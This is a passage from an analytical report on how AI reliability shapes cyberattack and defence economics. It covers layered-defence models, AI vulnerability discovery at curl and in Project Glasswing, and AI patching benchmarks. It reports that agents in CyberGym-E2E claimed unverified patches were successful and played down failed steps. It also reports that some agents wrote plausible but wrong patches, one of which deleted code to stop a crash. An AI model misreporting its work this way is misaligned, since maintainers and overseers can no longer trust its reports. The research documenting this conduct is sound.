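The discussion so far has assumed one attacker, but AI may also increase the number of attackers. Lohn (2025) examines this possibility mathematically in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a target that withstands the first attempt usually withstands them all. Lohn asks what would happen if AI made each attempt different.

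The model builds on two strategies, blockade and delay, from *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019). In a blockade, the defender uses enough layers that nobody gets through all of them. If each layer fails with probability q, an attacker passes n independent layers with probability q^n. With ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attackers gets through is about one in a thousand. Keeping the chance that low against 200,000 times as many attackers (a million) takes only two and a half times as many layers (25).

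In a delay strategy, every layer eventually falls, and the defender relies on catching the intruder before that happens. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers learn as they go, so a layer they have beaten stays beaten. Each try has a 5 per cent chance of beating a layer and a 5 per cent chance of being detected. Lohn calculates that 15 layers would keep the chance of even one breach below 5 per cent.

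That figure is too low because the calculation assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times, 19 per layer. Some attackers fail fewer times and so get through before anyone notices. By the formula above, each attacker has a 51 per cent chance of beating a layer undetected and about one chance in 22,000 of beating all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would be expected to succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent takes 22 layers.

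Lohn's broader point still holds after the correction, since three or four more layers can offset a tenfold increase in attackers. Those layers have to fail independently, which is hard to arrange. But attackers may not be independent either. Lohn showed in 2019 that similar attackers are easier to stop, and thousands of criminals using the same few models might well be similar.

### How much error different attacks tolerate

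Opportunistic attacks tolerate the most errors. A ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) can move on to another company when one catches it. With a 21 per cent chance of success at each target, it has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success across ten targets. But Lohn notes that more attempts also give defenders more chances to trace the gang.

A thief who wants the designs of one particular engine can only try the company that has them. In a targeted attack like this, the 21 per cent is the thief's entire chance of success, at least until the thief can return with new tools. The thief can tolerate mistakes while preparing and after taking the designs, when detection comes too late to stop the theft. Between those stages, an AI agent's mistakes could expose the attack in time for the company to stop it.

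Spies who want to stay inside a network for years need reliability for much longer. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance each month of making a mistake that gives it away, its chance of going undetected for two years is 29 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require a monthly risk below half a per cent. Lohn points out that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts, and so give up much of the speed that AI offers.

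Sabotage of physical equipment may tolerate the least error, because the attacker has to make an unfamiliar machine do something specific, often at a chosen moment. The best evidence is *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer's study of why state-run computer attacks achieve less than people expect. Maschmeyer argues that secret operations trade off speed, intensity (how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach) and control over the target and the effects. Moving faster leaves less time to study the target, so the attackers make more mistakes. Larger effects require getting into more systems, or more sensitive ones, which makes discovery more likely. More control takes more time. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took about five years to develop and was discovered because it had spread beyond its target.

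Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine, all of them attributed to hackers sponsored by Russia:

| Target or name | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power, for up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
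| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Commands went to the wrong addresses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disruption at a small number of targets | It was too limited to matter |

The 2016 attack shows how little error such an operation can tolerate. The hackers had built software that could in theory have damaged equipment permanently. But they missed that the control system reversed the order of network addresses when it carried out commands, so their software sent nonsense and much of their 31 months of work was wasted. An AI that occasionally invents a detail could ruin a similar operation in the same way, unless its users could rehearse on an identical system.

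NotPetya complicates the claim that attackers need reliability. It was quick to build and ran out of control, yet it did by far the most damage, cutting Ukraine's economic output by about 0.5 per cent that year. Maschmeyer counts the spread as a failure of control, and it led to American sanctions and criminal charges against six Russian officers. But the spread would have mattered little to an attacker who wanted only havoc, so destruction needs much less reliability when the attacker doesn't care whom it hits.

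Five operations in a single conflict illustrate a trade-off better than they prove one. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what such operations can achieve ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that anything relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that the operations tend to be less effective when the goal is more urgent and important. Some of the slowness may also come from the organisations involved. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could take hours because it inherited an intelligence agency's patient habits, not because the technology requires it.

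AI could ease the trade-off by studying a target faster and more thoroughly than people can. Lohn doubts that this would speed up whole campaigns much, because a campaign is only as fast as its slowest step. For example, attackers would still have to wait for somebody to open a phishing email.

### Victims who will not pay

Attackers also lose money on their own false positives. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, defines these as targets that an attacker pursues but gains nothing from. Suppose a share s of all targets would pay, each payer brings a net profit of G, and each of the others costs C in wasted effort. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if sG is greater than (1 − s)C, which means

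s > C / (G + C)

If 1 per cent of people would pay, each payer has to bring in 99 times what it costs to pursue one who won't.

Herley uses this to explain why so many scam emails tell the same absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering the people who reply takes a lot of work. A ridiculous story puts off most of those who would back out later, leaving the scammer with the most gullible. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails make money. It suggests that the story may just be what poorly equipped beginners use, but the inequality holds even if that is true.

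A limited budget makes attackers more cautious still. Herley imagines an attacker who has $10,000 and spends $20 on each target, with one target in a thousand paying. However large the prize, the attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before the first success. In *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) makes a related objection to the defender's dilemma, arguing that attackers cannot invest equally in every method, so they choose the ones that work in the most situations, and defenders can concentrate on those.

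An AI that wrongly marks people or companies as promising targets harms the attacker when the follow-up is expensive, but does very little harm when the AI can do the follow-up too. If the attacker makes a profit of $2,000 from each target who pays, cutting the cost of each wasted pursuit from $20 to 20 cents lowers the share who must pay for the attacker to break even from about 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Some costs are harder to cut. Herley points out that thieves may steal bank passwords by the million but still have to recruit people to move the money.

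### Alarms that nobody answers

All the arguments for an intruder's dilemma depend on d, which is easy to overestimate. Software has to record the failed try, and then people have to recognise it as an attack and act before the intruder is finished. Suppose a company's systems record 80 per cent of failed tries, its analysts recognise a quarter of those as an attack, and they act in time on half of the ones they recognise. Then d is 10 per cent, and an AI that succeeds on 5 per cent of its tries gets in 34 per cent of the time. If d were 80 per cent, the same AI would get in 6 per cent of the time.

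Failures of this kind happen in practice. All the Ukrainian power companies involved in the 2015 blackout had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but according to Maschmeyer none of them reported it or acted on it. He attributes the hackers' continued access mainly to luck. Bejtlich similarly cautioned in 2009 that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and that other departments usually own the computers. An overloaded SOC may also never reach the right alert in its queue.

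An attacker's mistakes do not always trigger an alert. When AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. If that product had been the only monitoring in place, d would have been zero however many mistakes the agents made.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on speed. In Lohn's model of delay, an intruder passes n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time it takes to beat each layer. If each of five layers takes a day and defenders need five days on average to find an intruder, the chance is 37 per cent. An AI that works ten times faster raises it to 90 per cent. If AI also makes detection ten times faster, the chance returns to 37 per cent, although the attacker can now run more campaigns in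 the same time. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for instance by requiring a person to approve large transfers of data.

Large organisations have people on watch around the clock. Lohn notes that smaller ones generally can't afford this, though AI that investigates alerts by itself could change that. The Belfer Center's *How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* recommends buying the service from specialist companies, which see attacks on many customers and can learn what normal behaviour looks like. Without either, a small firm may not look for an intruder who arrives on Friday evening until Monday morning, and an AI that fails 95 times in 100 can make many attempts in that time.

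## Who bears the cost of false reports when AI searches for software flaws?

Open-source code is public, so anyone can download it and search it for flaws on their own computer, where no defender will notice a failed attempt. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan describes such a search with o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a known vulnerability.) Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of Linux that shares files over a network. While logging a user in, ksmbd could keep using memory it had already given up, a mistake called a use-after-free. To test whether o3 would find the same flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code, with instructions to look for use-after-frees and to report nothing rather than something doubtful. Heelan ran the same request 100 times.

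o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, missed it in 66, and produced 28 false reports. Those figures add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain. A couple of runs may have contained more than one report, or one of the numbers may be a slip.

In the cost formula, the chance of a true report per run (p) is then 0.08 and the chance of a false one (f) is 0.28. Somebody has to check (p + f)/p reports for each true find, which comes to 4.5. If a check takes an expert an hour, at $100, each true find costs $450 in checking. (If the 28 should have been 26, it costs $425.)

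More code made the results much worse. Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines to see whether a simple tool could hand it whole files, and o3 found the known flaw in one of 100 runs. But another run described a similar flaw in the code that logs a user off, which Heelan had not known about. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. At that ratio, an expert would check 51 reports for each true one, at a cost of $5,100.

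False reports can also hide true ones. Heelan realised from the report on the new flaw that the fix proposed for the first flaw was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier reports had described the same problem, but so many of the reports were wrong that Heelan doubted anybody would have read them all carefully enough to notice.

When a reader objected that language models don't really reason about code, Heelan replied that if the answers can be verified, "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense". An automatic test that costs ten cents would cut the cost of checking in the first experiment from $450 to 45 cents.

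### A crash as proof

Such a test exists for some kinds of flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 widely used programs. An AI agent gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The researchers run this input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the patch. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't, which shows that it triggered that flaw and not another. People who do this work by hand need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

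In 2025 the best result on all the tasks was 17.9 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22 per cent on a sample of 300 when it could reason at length. By May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported 88.45 per cent for a system in which more than 100 AI agents look for flaws, debate them and try to prove them. The security company NSFOCUS has reported 95.02 per cent, with one try per task. Differences at that level may not mean much, since depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* attributes some of the remaining failures to the test itself, such as descriptions that don't match the patch.

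All these systems knew which flaw they were looking for. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) withheld the description and asked agents to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The best agent, GPT-5.4, triggered a crash in 67.9 per cent of 920 tasks, with at most $10 and 90 minutes for each. It then produced a patch that passed the tests in 65.9 per cent of tasks, but the patch also stopped the flaw the researchers had in mind in only 22.2 per cent. In the other cases it had usually found a different flaw. That would be just as useful to an attacker, but a maintainer (one of the people who look after an open-source program) would be glad of the extra fix and still have the original flaw.

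The agents' accounts were less dependable than the crashes. In failed attempts, Shi and colleagues saw agents claim a successful patch without having verified it, or emphasize the steps that had worked and play down those that hadn't. Retrying alone did little because agents usually made similar mistakes the second time. When the researchers explained what had gone wrong, a second attempt raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 34.1 to 41.2 per cent.

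Running a crash test takes equally little effort for an attacker and a maintainer, so an unreliable AI is well suited to finding flaws for either of them. Wang and colleagues also ran two models on 431 projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, in which the researchers found 22 previously unreported flaws, and GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and 7 new flaws. People still had to go through the crashes and decide which ones had the same cause.

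Only four of those flaws turned up in both models' results, so a maintainer who had searched with GPT-5 alone would have missed three of the seven that an attacker could have found with the weaker GPT-4.1. The numbers are small, but they suggest that in 2025 the stronger model missed a large share of the flaws the weaker one found.

Some of the agents' failures were also valuable. While trying to reproduce old flaws, the agents wrote 759 inputs that crashed even the patched version, which CyberGym counts as failures. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version of the software, and the researchers traced them to nine new flaws. An attacker looking for any usable flaw would have kept those inputs.

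However, crash tests detect only a narrow range of flaws. CyberGym covers memory errors in C and C++ programs. The dental clinic's missing check would never cause a crash, because the software runs normally even when it shows a stranger somebody else's record. Recognising that as a flaw requires knowing who is supposed to see what.

The search itself has become very cheap. In Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, a model listed as Wonder ranked first on 5 November 2026, scoring 80.36 per cent at $3.66 a test. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36 per cent at five cents a test, or about seven cents for each success. At that price, if a person has to assess a find, the assessment accounts for nearly all of its cost.

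### Reports that somebody else has to read

So far the formula has covered cases where whoever pays for the runs also checks the results. When an outsider sends a report to a software project, the sender pays for the run but the maintainers have to check the report, so the sender has little reason to keep false reports down.

Rewards make the burden of false reports on maintainers worse. Suppose a project pays $500 for each genuine flaw, and an AI-written report costs the sender $1. Sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 500 is true. At that break-even point, if checking each report takes an hour of a maintainer's time, at $100 an hour, the project spends $50,000 on checking for every true report. Attackers searching for flaws normally have to judge only the output of their own tools, and can discard it unread.

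Something like this happened to curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, with perhaps thirty billion installations. On 6 May 2025 its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent in worthless AI-generated reports, or "AI slop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared their effect to a DDoS, an attack that disables a website by flooding it with traffic, and said the project hadn't yet received one valid report made with AI help. Curl stopped paying for reports altogether at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

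Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that the new challenge, "high volume, high quality", is much harder. By late May, he writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Somebody has to verify each report and judge how serious it is. If the vulnerability is real, they also have to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

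In 2025, AI's errors were clearly what hurt defenders. A year later the models made far fewer mistakes, but maintainers had more work than before, because there were many more accurate reports and those take time to handle too. By then most of the strain came from the number of reports and how little they mattered, which complicates the claim that errors are what hurt defenders.

The maintainers also benefit from AI tools. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, these tools led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg says AI finds security flaws significantly better than any earlier kind of code analyser, and that a project which doesn't use it leaves attackers time to find those flaws first.

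In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview also scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours curl's security team had reduced these to one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. So the model mostly described the code's behaviour correctly but was usually wrong about whether it mattered for security.

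### What the 94.2 per cent refers to

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. Partner companies and open-source groups use Mythos to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for that open-source work on a dashboard, along with a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The figures below are for 2 November 2026 and have different denominators, so they are easy to misread.

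| What Anthropic or VulnCheck counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 | 37,966 candidates | 17% |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 | 6,376 reviewed | 94.2% |
| Reports sent without outside review | 3,225 | 5,087 reports sent | 63% |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 | 5,087 reports sent | 12% |
| Entries marked as duplicates | 1,654 | 7,349 ledger entries | 23% |
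| Entries withdrawn | 419 | 7,349 ledger entries | 6% |
| Entries marked as fixed | 217 | 7,349 ledger entries | 3% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has reviewed it. Six outside security firms have reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. For each one, a firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report if it is real. The true-positive rate of 94.2 per cent applies only to the reviewed candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the sample isn't random and the rate among the other 31,590 candidates could be quite different.

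The last three rows come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity. VulnCheck divides most of its counts by all 37,966 candidates. It finds that maintainers have fixed 217, or 0.6 per cent, which Garrity calls a staggering failure. But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. Anthropic knows of patches for 629 of those, or 12 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while the 217 include only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

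Twelve per cent is still low. It should rise, because some of the reports were recent, but fixes are lagging well behind new candidates. VulnCheck found that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added 11,813 candidates, while the number of ledger entries marked as fixed rose by 15. Anthropic's own count of patches rose faster, from 421 at the time of Garrity's September review to 629, or about one new patch for every 57 new candidates.

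VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2 per cent because so many findings turned out to be duplicates. Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic's definitions don't support this reading. In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that proved to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so it can still be a real bug. Flaws that somebody else already knew about fall under "withdrawn" or get a separate verdict.

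The duplicates do matter for the cost of checking, because Anthropic says it had already reported many of them. On 8 October, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, recounts, the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. By 2 November that count had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting reports that repeated its other findings, and some that it had withdrawn. If the two counts cover the same thing, at least a third of the unchecked reports were repeats or retractions, and maintainers may have spent time on them before Anthropic noticed. (The share could be higher, since Anthropic may have sent more reports in the meantime.)

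The 94.2 per cent rate also includes bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because no attacker could reach that part of the code. The outside firms decide whether a finding is valid, and Anthropic learns only later what the maintainers think. The maintainers often disagree with Claude about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ledger entries that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

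### Forty-five reports to curl

curl shows how far apart the two standards can be. On 5 November 2026 it received 45 vulnerability reports at once from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers ask for it. VulnCheck's review, four days later, covered the 34 that were public by then. curl had rejected 19 of them as vulnerabilities and accepted six as low-severity, and nine were still waiting. Stenberg has since given the verdict on all 45:

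| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 correctly identified something wrong with the code, a precision of 91 per cent, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2. Five correctly identified a vulnerability, a precision of 11 per cent. Anthropic's reviewers apply roughly the first standard, but the second determines how much work a report causes. curl had recently raised its threshold for vulnerabilities, which lowers the second figure somewhat. Even so, Stenberg says that ordinary bugs made up about 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in the year, compared with 80 per cent of these 45.

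Most of the reports included an input that reproduced the problem, so it was easy to confirm that the code misbehaved, but people had to decide whether the misbehaviour could hurt anybody. Stenberg complains that AI models keep coming up with strange combinations of options that no real application would use. Someone who knows how people use curl can dismiss these reports, but only after reading several hundred lines of explanation.

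Suppose an attacker had the same 45 reports in random order and could use any of the five real vulnerabilities. (This assumption favors the attacker, since all five were of low severity.) The attacker stops at the first real one, so they check a false report only if it comes before all five. The chance of that is one in six, because the false report and the five real ones are equally likely to come first. On average, the attacker checks about seven of the 40 false reports, while the maintainers have to check all 40.

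The difference shrinks when usable flaws are rare. If only one of the 45 reports were usable, each false report would have an even chance of coming before it, and the attacker would check 22 of the 44 on average. If none were usable, the attacker would check every report and get nothing. Turning a flaw into a working attack can also take much more effort than confirming a crash, and few of the flaws AI has found so far are known to have been used in attacks. The attacker therefore saves work only when the program has several usable flaws, much as Paddy did. A well-tested program like curl saves the attacker less work than most programs do.

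Maintainers can't simply ignore the reports, because one of them may be serious. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to find a flaw in curl, CVE-2026-92392, that lets a malicious server run its own code on a computer that is uploading a file to it. Stenberg calls it one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time and rated it high, a level curl had last used in October 2023. He didn't rate it critical because the attack needs so many conditions at once, including an upload of about the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, that the most likely result is a crash.

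### Where the work goes

Anthropic says fixes lag behind findings because people can't check the findings fast enough. On its dashboard, the company calls independent human review "the rate limiting step". In October it said it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Review appears to be only part of the delay. On the dashboard, the outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports have gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 will be repeats or flaws that were already public, but Anthropic says that many are real bugs it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Delay can also waste the work of checking and reporting a flaw. In September, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

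Cornelißen objects that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products aren't counted. Including them could change the assessment considerably, because a company that searches its own code has paid staff, knows which parts matter, and can slow the search when the backlog grows. Microsoft says its system found all 21 flaws planted in a test program, with no false positives. But Microsoft designed the test, and it doesn't show how many flaws the company has fixed in its real products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement for its own products, though the individual numbers are correct.

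People who send reports can do more of the checking themselves. Cornelißen runs a small project that searches open-source software with AI and confirms each finding before a maintainer sees it. The project has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. That is far better than 12 per cent, but the figure comes from the project's founder and covers only a few programs. Checking each finding also limits how many flaws the project reports.

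With the OSS Scanner, by contrast, Anthropic finds the flaws and maintainers sort them. The maintainers have at least signed up for this, and they know their code better than an outside firm does. Stenberg adds that somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems separately. But he is thinking about leaving the programme if its findings stay so trivial.

Money could pay for more checking. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and is offering $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for more searching and for whatever checking an AI can do, but not for salaries. Stenberg would like the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect them to.

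curl has tried doing less. In the summer of 2026 it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, and "nothing much happened really", according to Bressers (2026), in *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan*, an interview with two of its developers. Bressers sums up their view as that finding a vulnerability has become dramatically cheaper while fixing one costs the same as before. One quiet month in an unusually well-kept program doesn't show that other projects could safely do this.

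Since 26 October curl has also asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90 per cent of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg admits that the change gives attackers slightly more time to use these flaws before a patched version comes out, which is worse for curl's users, but says the project saw no way to avoid it.

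## Can AI that is sometimes wrong repair software safely?

An AI that found flaws and also wrote patches could help maintainers catch up with their backlog, but its mistakes would end up in software that people use every day.

Suppose the dental clinic's programmer asks a model to fix the page that shows strangers' records. The model adds a check that the record belongs to the logged-in user. The programmer repeats the thief's trick of changing the number in the address, and the page doesn't open. She then logs in as a test patient and sees the right appointments. On Monday, parents can no longer see their children's appointments. The printable version of every record, which has its own address, still opens for anybody.

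Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The clinic's patch is plausible but has two errors. Parents will complain about one within hours, but the other is on the printable page, which nobody at the clinic has a reason to check until a thief finds it.

A full repair takes seven steps, and an AI can go wrong at any of them:

| Step | What an AI error does | Who notices |
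|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Nothing crashes, or a different flaw causes the crash | The programmer, usually within minutes |
| Find its cause | The patch goes in the wrong place | Often nobody, if the symptom disappears |
| Write the patch | The code doesn't compile, or it does the wrong thing | The compiler in the first case, perhaps nobody in the second |
| Show that the flaw is gone | The flaw stays open by another route | The next attacker who tries that route |
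| Show that nothing else broke | A feature stops or gives wrong results | Users, after the release |
| Release the patch | An incomplete fix shows where the flaw is | Attackers who compare the old and new code |
| Install it everywhere | Working computers fail, possibly all at once | Everybody |

### A crash in one place, a mistake in another

mruby is a compact version of the programming language Ruby. A compiler first translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. When a command has 15 or more arguments (the values it works on), the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of one wrong number in the compiler, some commands with 15 arguments arrived unpacked. The virtual machine expected a list, read memory it should not have touched, and crashed.

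*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent tried to repair this flaw. The agent added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, whereas mruby's own developers had fixed the compiler. The agent's check stopped the crash, but the compiler still failed to pack the arguments. A similar command on another kind of data still read the wrong memory, and some inputs that didn't cause a crash silently produced wrong answers.

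Agents often patch the wrong part of a program, because a crash report shows where the program failed but not why. On the SEC-bench test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of 300 tasks, which only required it to stop the original input from crashing the program. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the functions named in the crash report, but 64 per cent of Codex's patches for those flaws changed one of the named functions. Weaker models did worse in *VulnRepairEval* (2025), which required a patch to defeat a working exploit. They typically looked in the wrong place in 60 to 78 per cent of attempts.

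Some of the successes on SEC-bench may also have come from memory of published fixes, which newly discovered flaws don't have. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches by three agents closely resembled the developers' published fixes.

### What closer checks find

To prevent this, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and altered the surrounding code. They then ran two further checks on each patch. In the first, automatic tools spent twenty minutes generating variants of the crashing input, typically a few dozen, and the patched program had to handle all of them without crashing. In the second, the program had to pass the project's own tests and give the same output as a correctly patched program on harmless inputs.

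Across 11 agents and 213 tasks, 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 per cent of tasks passed all the checks. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2 per cent of tasks, stopped its variants in 81.7 per cent, and completely solved 59.2 per cent. About half of its plausible but wrong patches were local guards like the one in mruby. Another agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting a block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

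Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents. Once an agent has stopped the crash, it has no obvious sign that it should keep working.

These figures probably understate how well AI handles ordinary repairs, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed. But they also miss some faulty repairs. When the researchers read the patches that had passed every check, they found that about 7 per cent of Codex's still left the cause partly unfixed.

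Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, instead judged patches by the tests developers often add when they fix a bug, which check how the program should now behave. They collected 112 bugs with such tests and hid the tests from the agents. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2 per cent of cases but passed the developers' tests in 60.7 per cent.

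One of the bugs was in range(), a function in the programming language PHP that makes lists of numbers. It crashed when given a number and an empty list. A cautious patch could raise an error unless both values are text, which would stop the crash and pass all the older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a digit written as text, such as 9.9 and '0'. The patch would reject that too, breaking any website that relied on that combination.

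A patch can fail a developer's test without being dangerous, because some of these tests also reflect the developers' preferences and a patch may solve the problem in a different but acceptable way. Reviewing patches by hand avoids this problem. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), researchers read 51 patches that had stopped a crash and judged 34 acceptable, including 17 that were equivalent to the developers' own repair.

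Reading a patch doesn't always show whether it is correct, either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for general software bugs, all of which had passed the usual tests. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches failed. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix. The auditors studied 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They could compare each patch with a known good fix, which a maintainer facing a new flaw doesn't have.

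### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest in automatic repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams ran AI systems on 53 software projects for about 143 hours and could not intervene once the systems had started. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that the answers would not be in the models' training data.

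DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. (DARPA says that teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified, but that is the share of all 63 flaws. They patched 80 per cent of the 54 they found.) A flaw counted as patched if any team patched it, so an organisation with only one of these systems should expect fewer patches.

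The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the contest by organisers and competitors, counts 25 flaws, of which the systems patched 12.

Teams earned up to six points for a patch and at most two for an input that triggered the flaw. They could gain up to seven more by correctly linking a patch to its flaw, or lose up to seven by linking it wrongly. The organisers also reduced a team's score on a project if too many of its submissions for that project were wrong. A team that was right 90 per cent of the time lost practically nothing, one right half the time lost 6 per cent, and one right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. These figures fit the formula 1 − (1 − r)^4 for the share of points kept, where r is the share of correct submissions.

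This penalty was mild. Only 31.7 per cent of the patches from one team, Theori, were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects, yet it lost just 16.3 points, or about 7 per cent of its score. The loss still dropped Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. A maintainer who received the same patches would have had to reject about two for every one worth keeping.

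*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest. The two highest-scoring teams, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, had 83.8 and 79.2 per cent of their patches accepted. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether a team's system kept running. Two of the leading systems' performance dropped midway through the final, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space filled their disks.

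Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using a model from early 2025. It produced patches for 53 that passed every automatic test, but experts found that 20 of these were wrong. Running the model cost $119.53. Checking the patches took one person a week, which at $100 an hour comes to about $4,000, or 97 per cent of the total cost. Even so, each correct patch cost only about $125, which suggests that careful human review can be affordable when experts are available.

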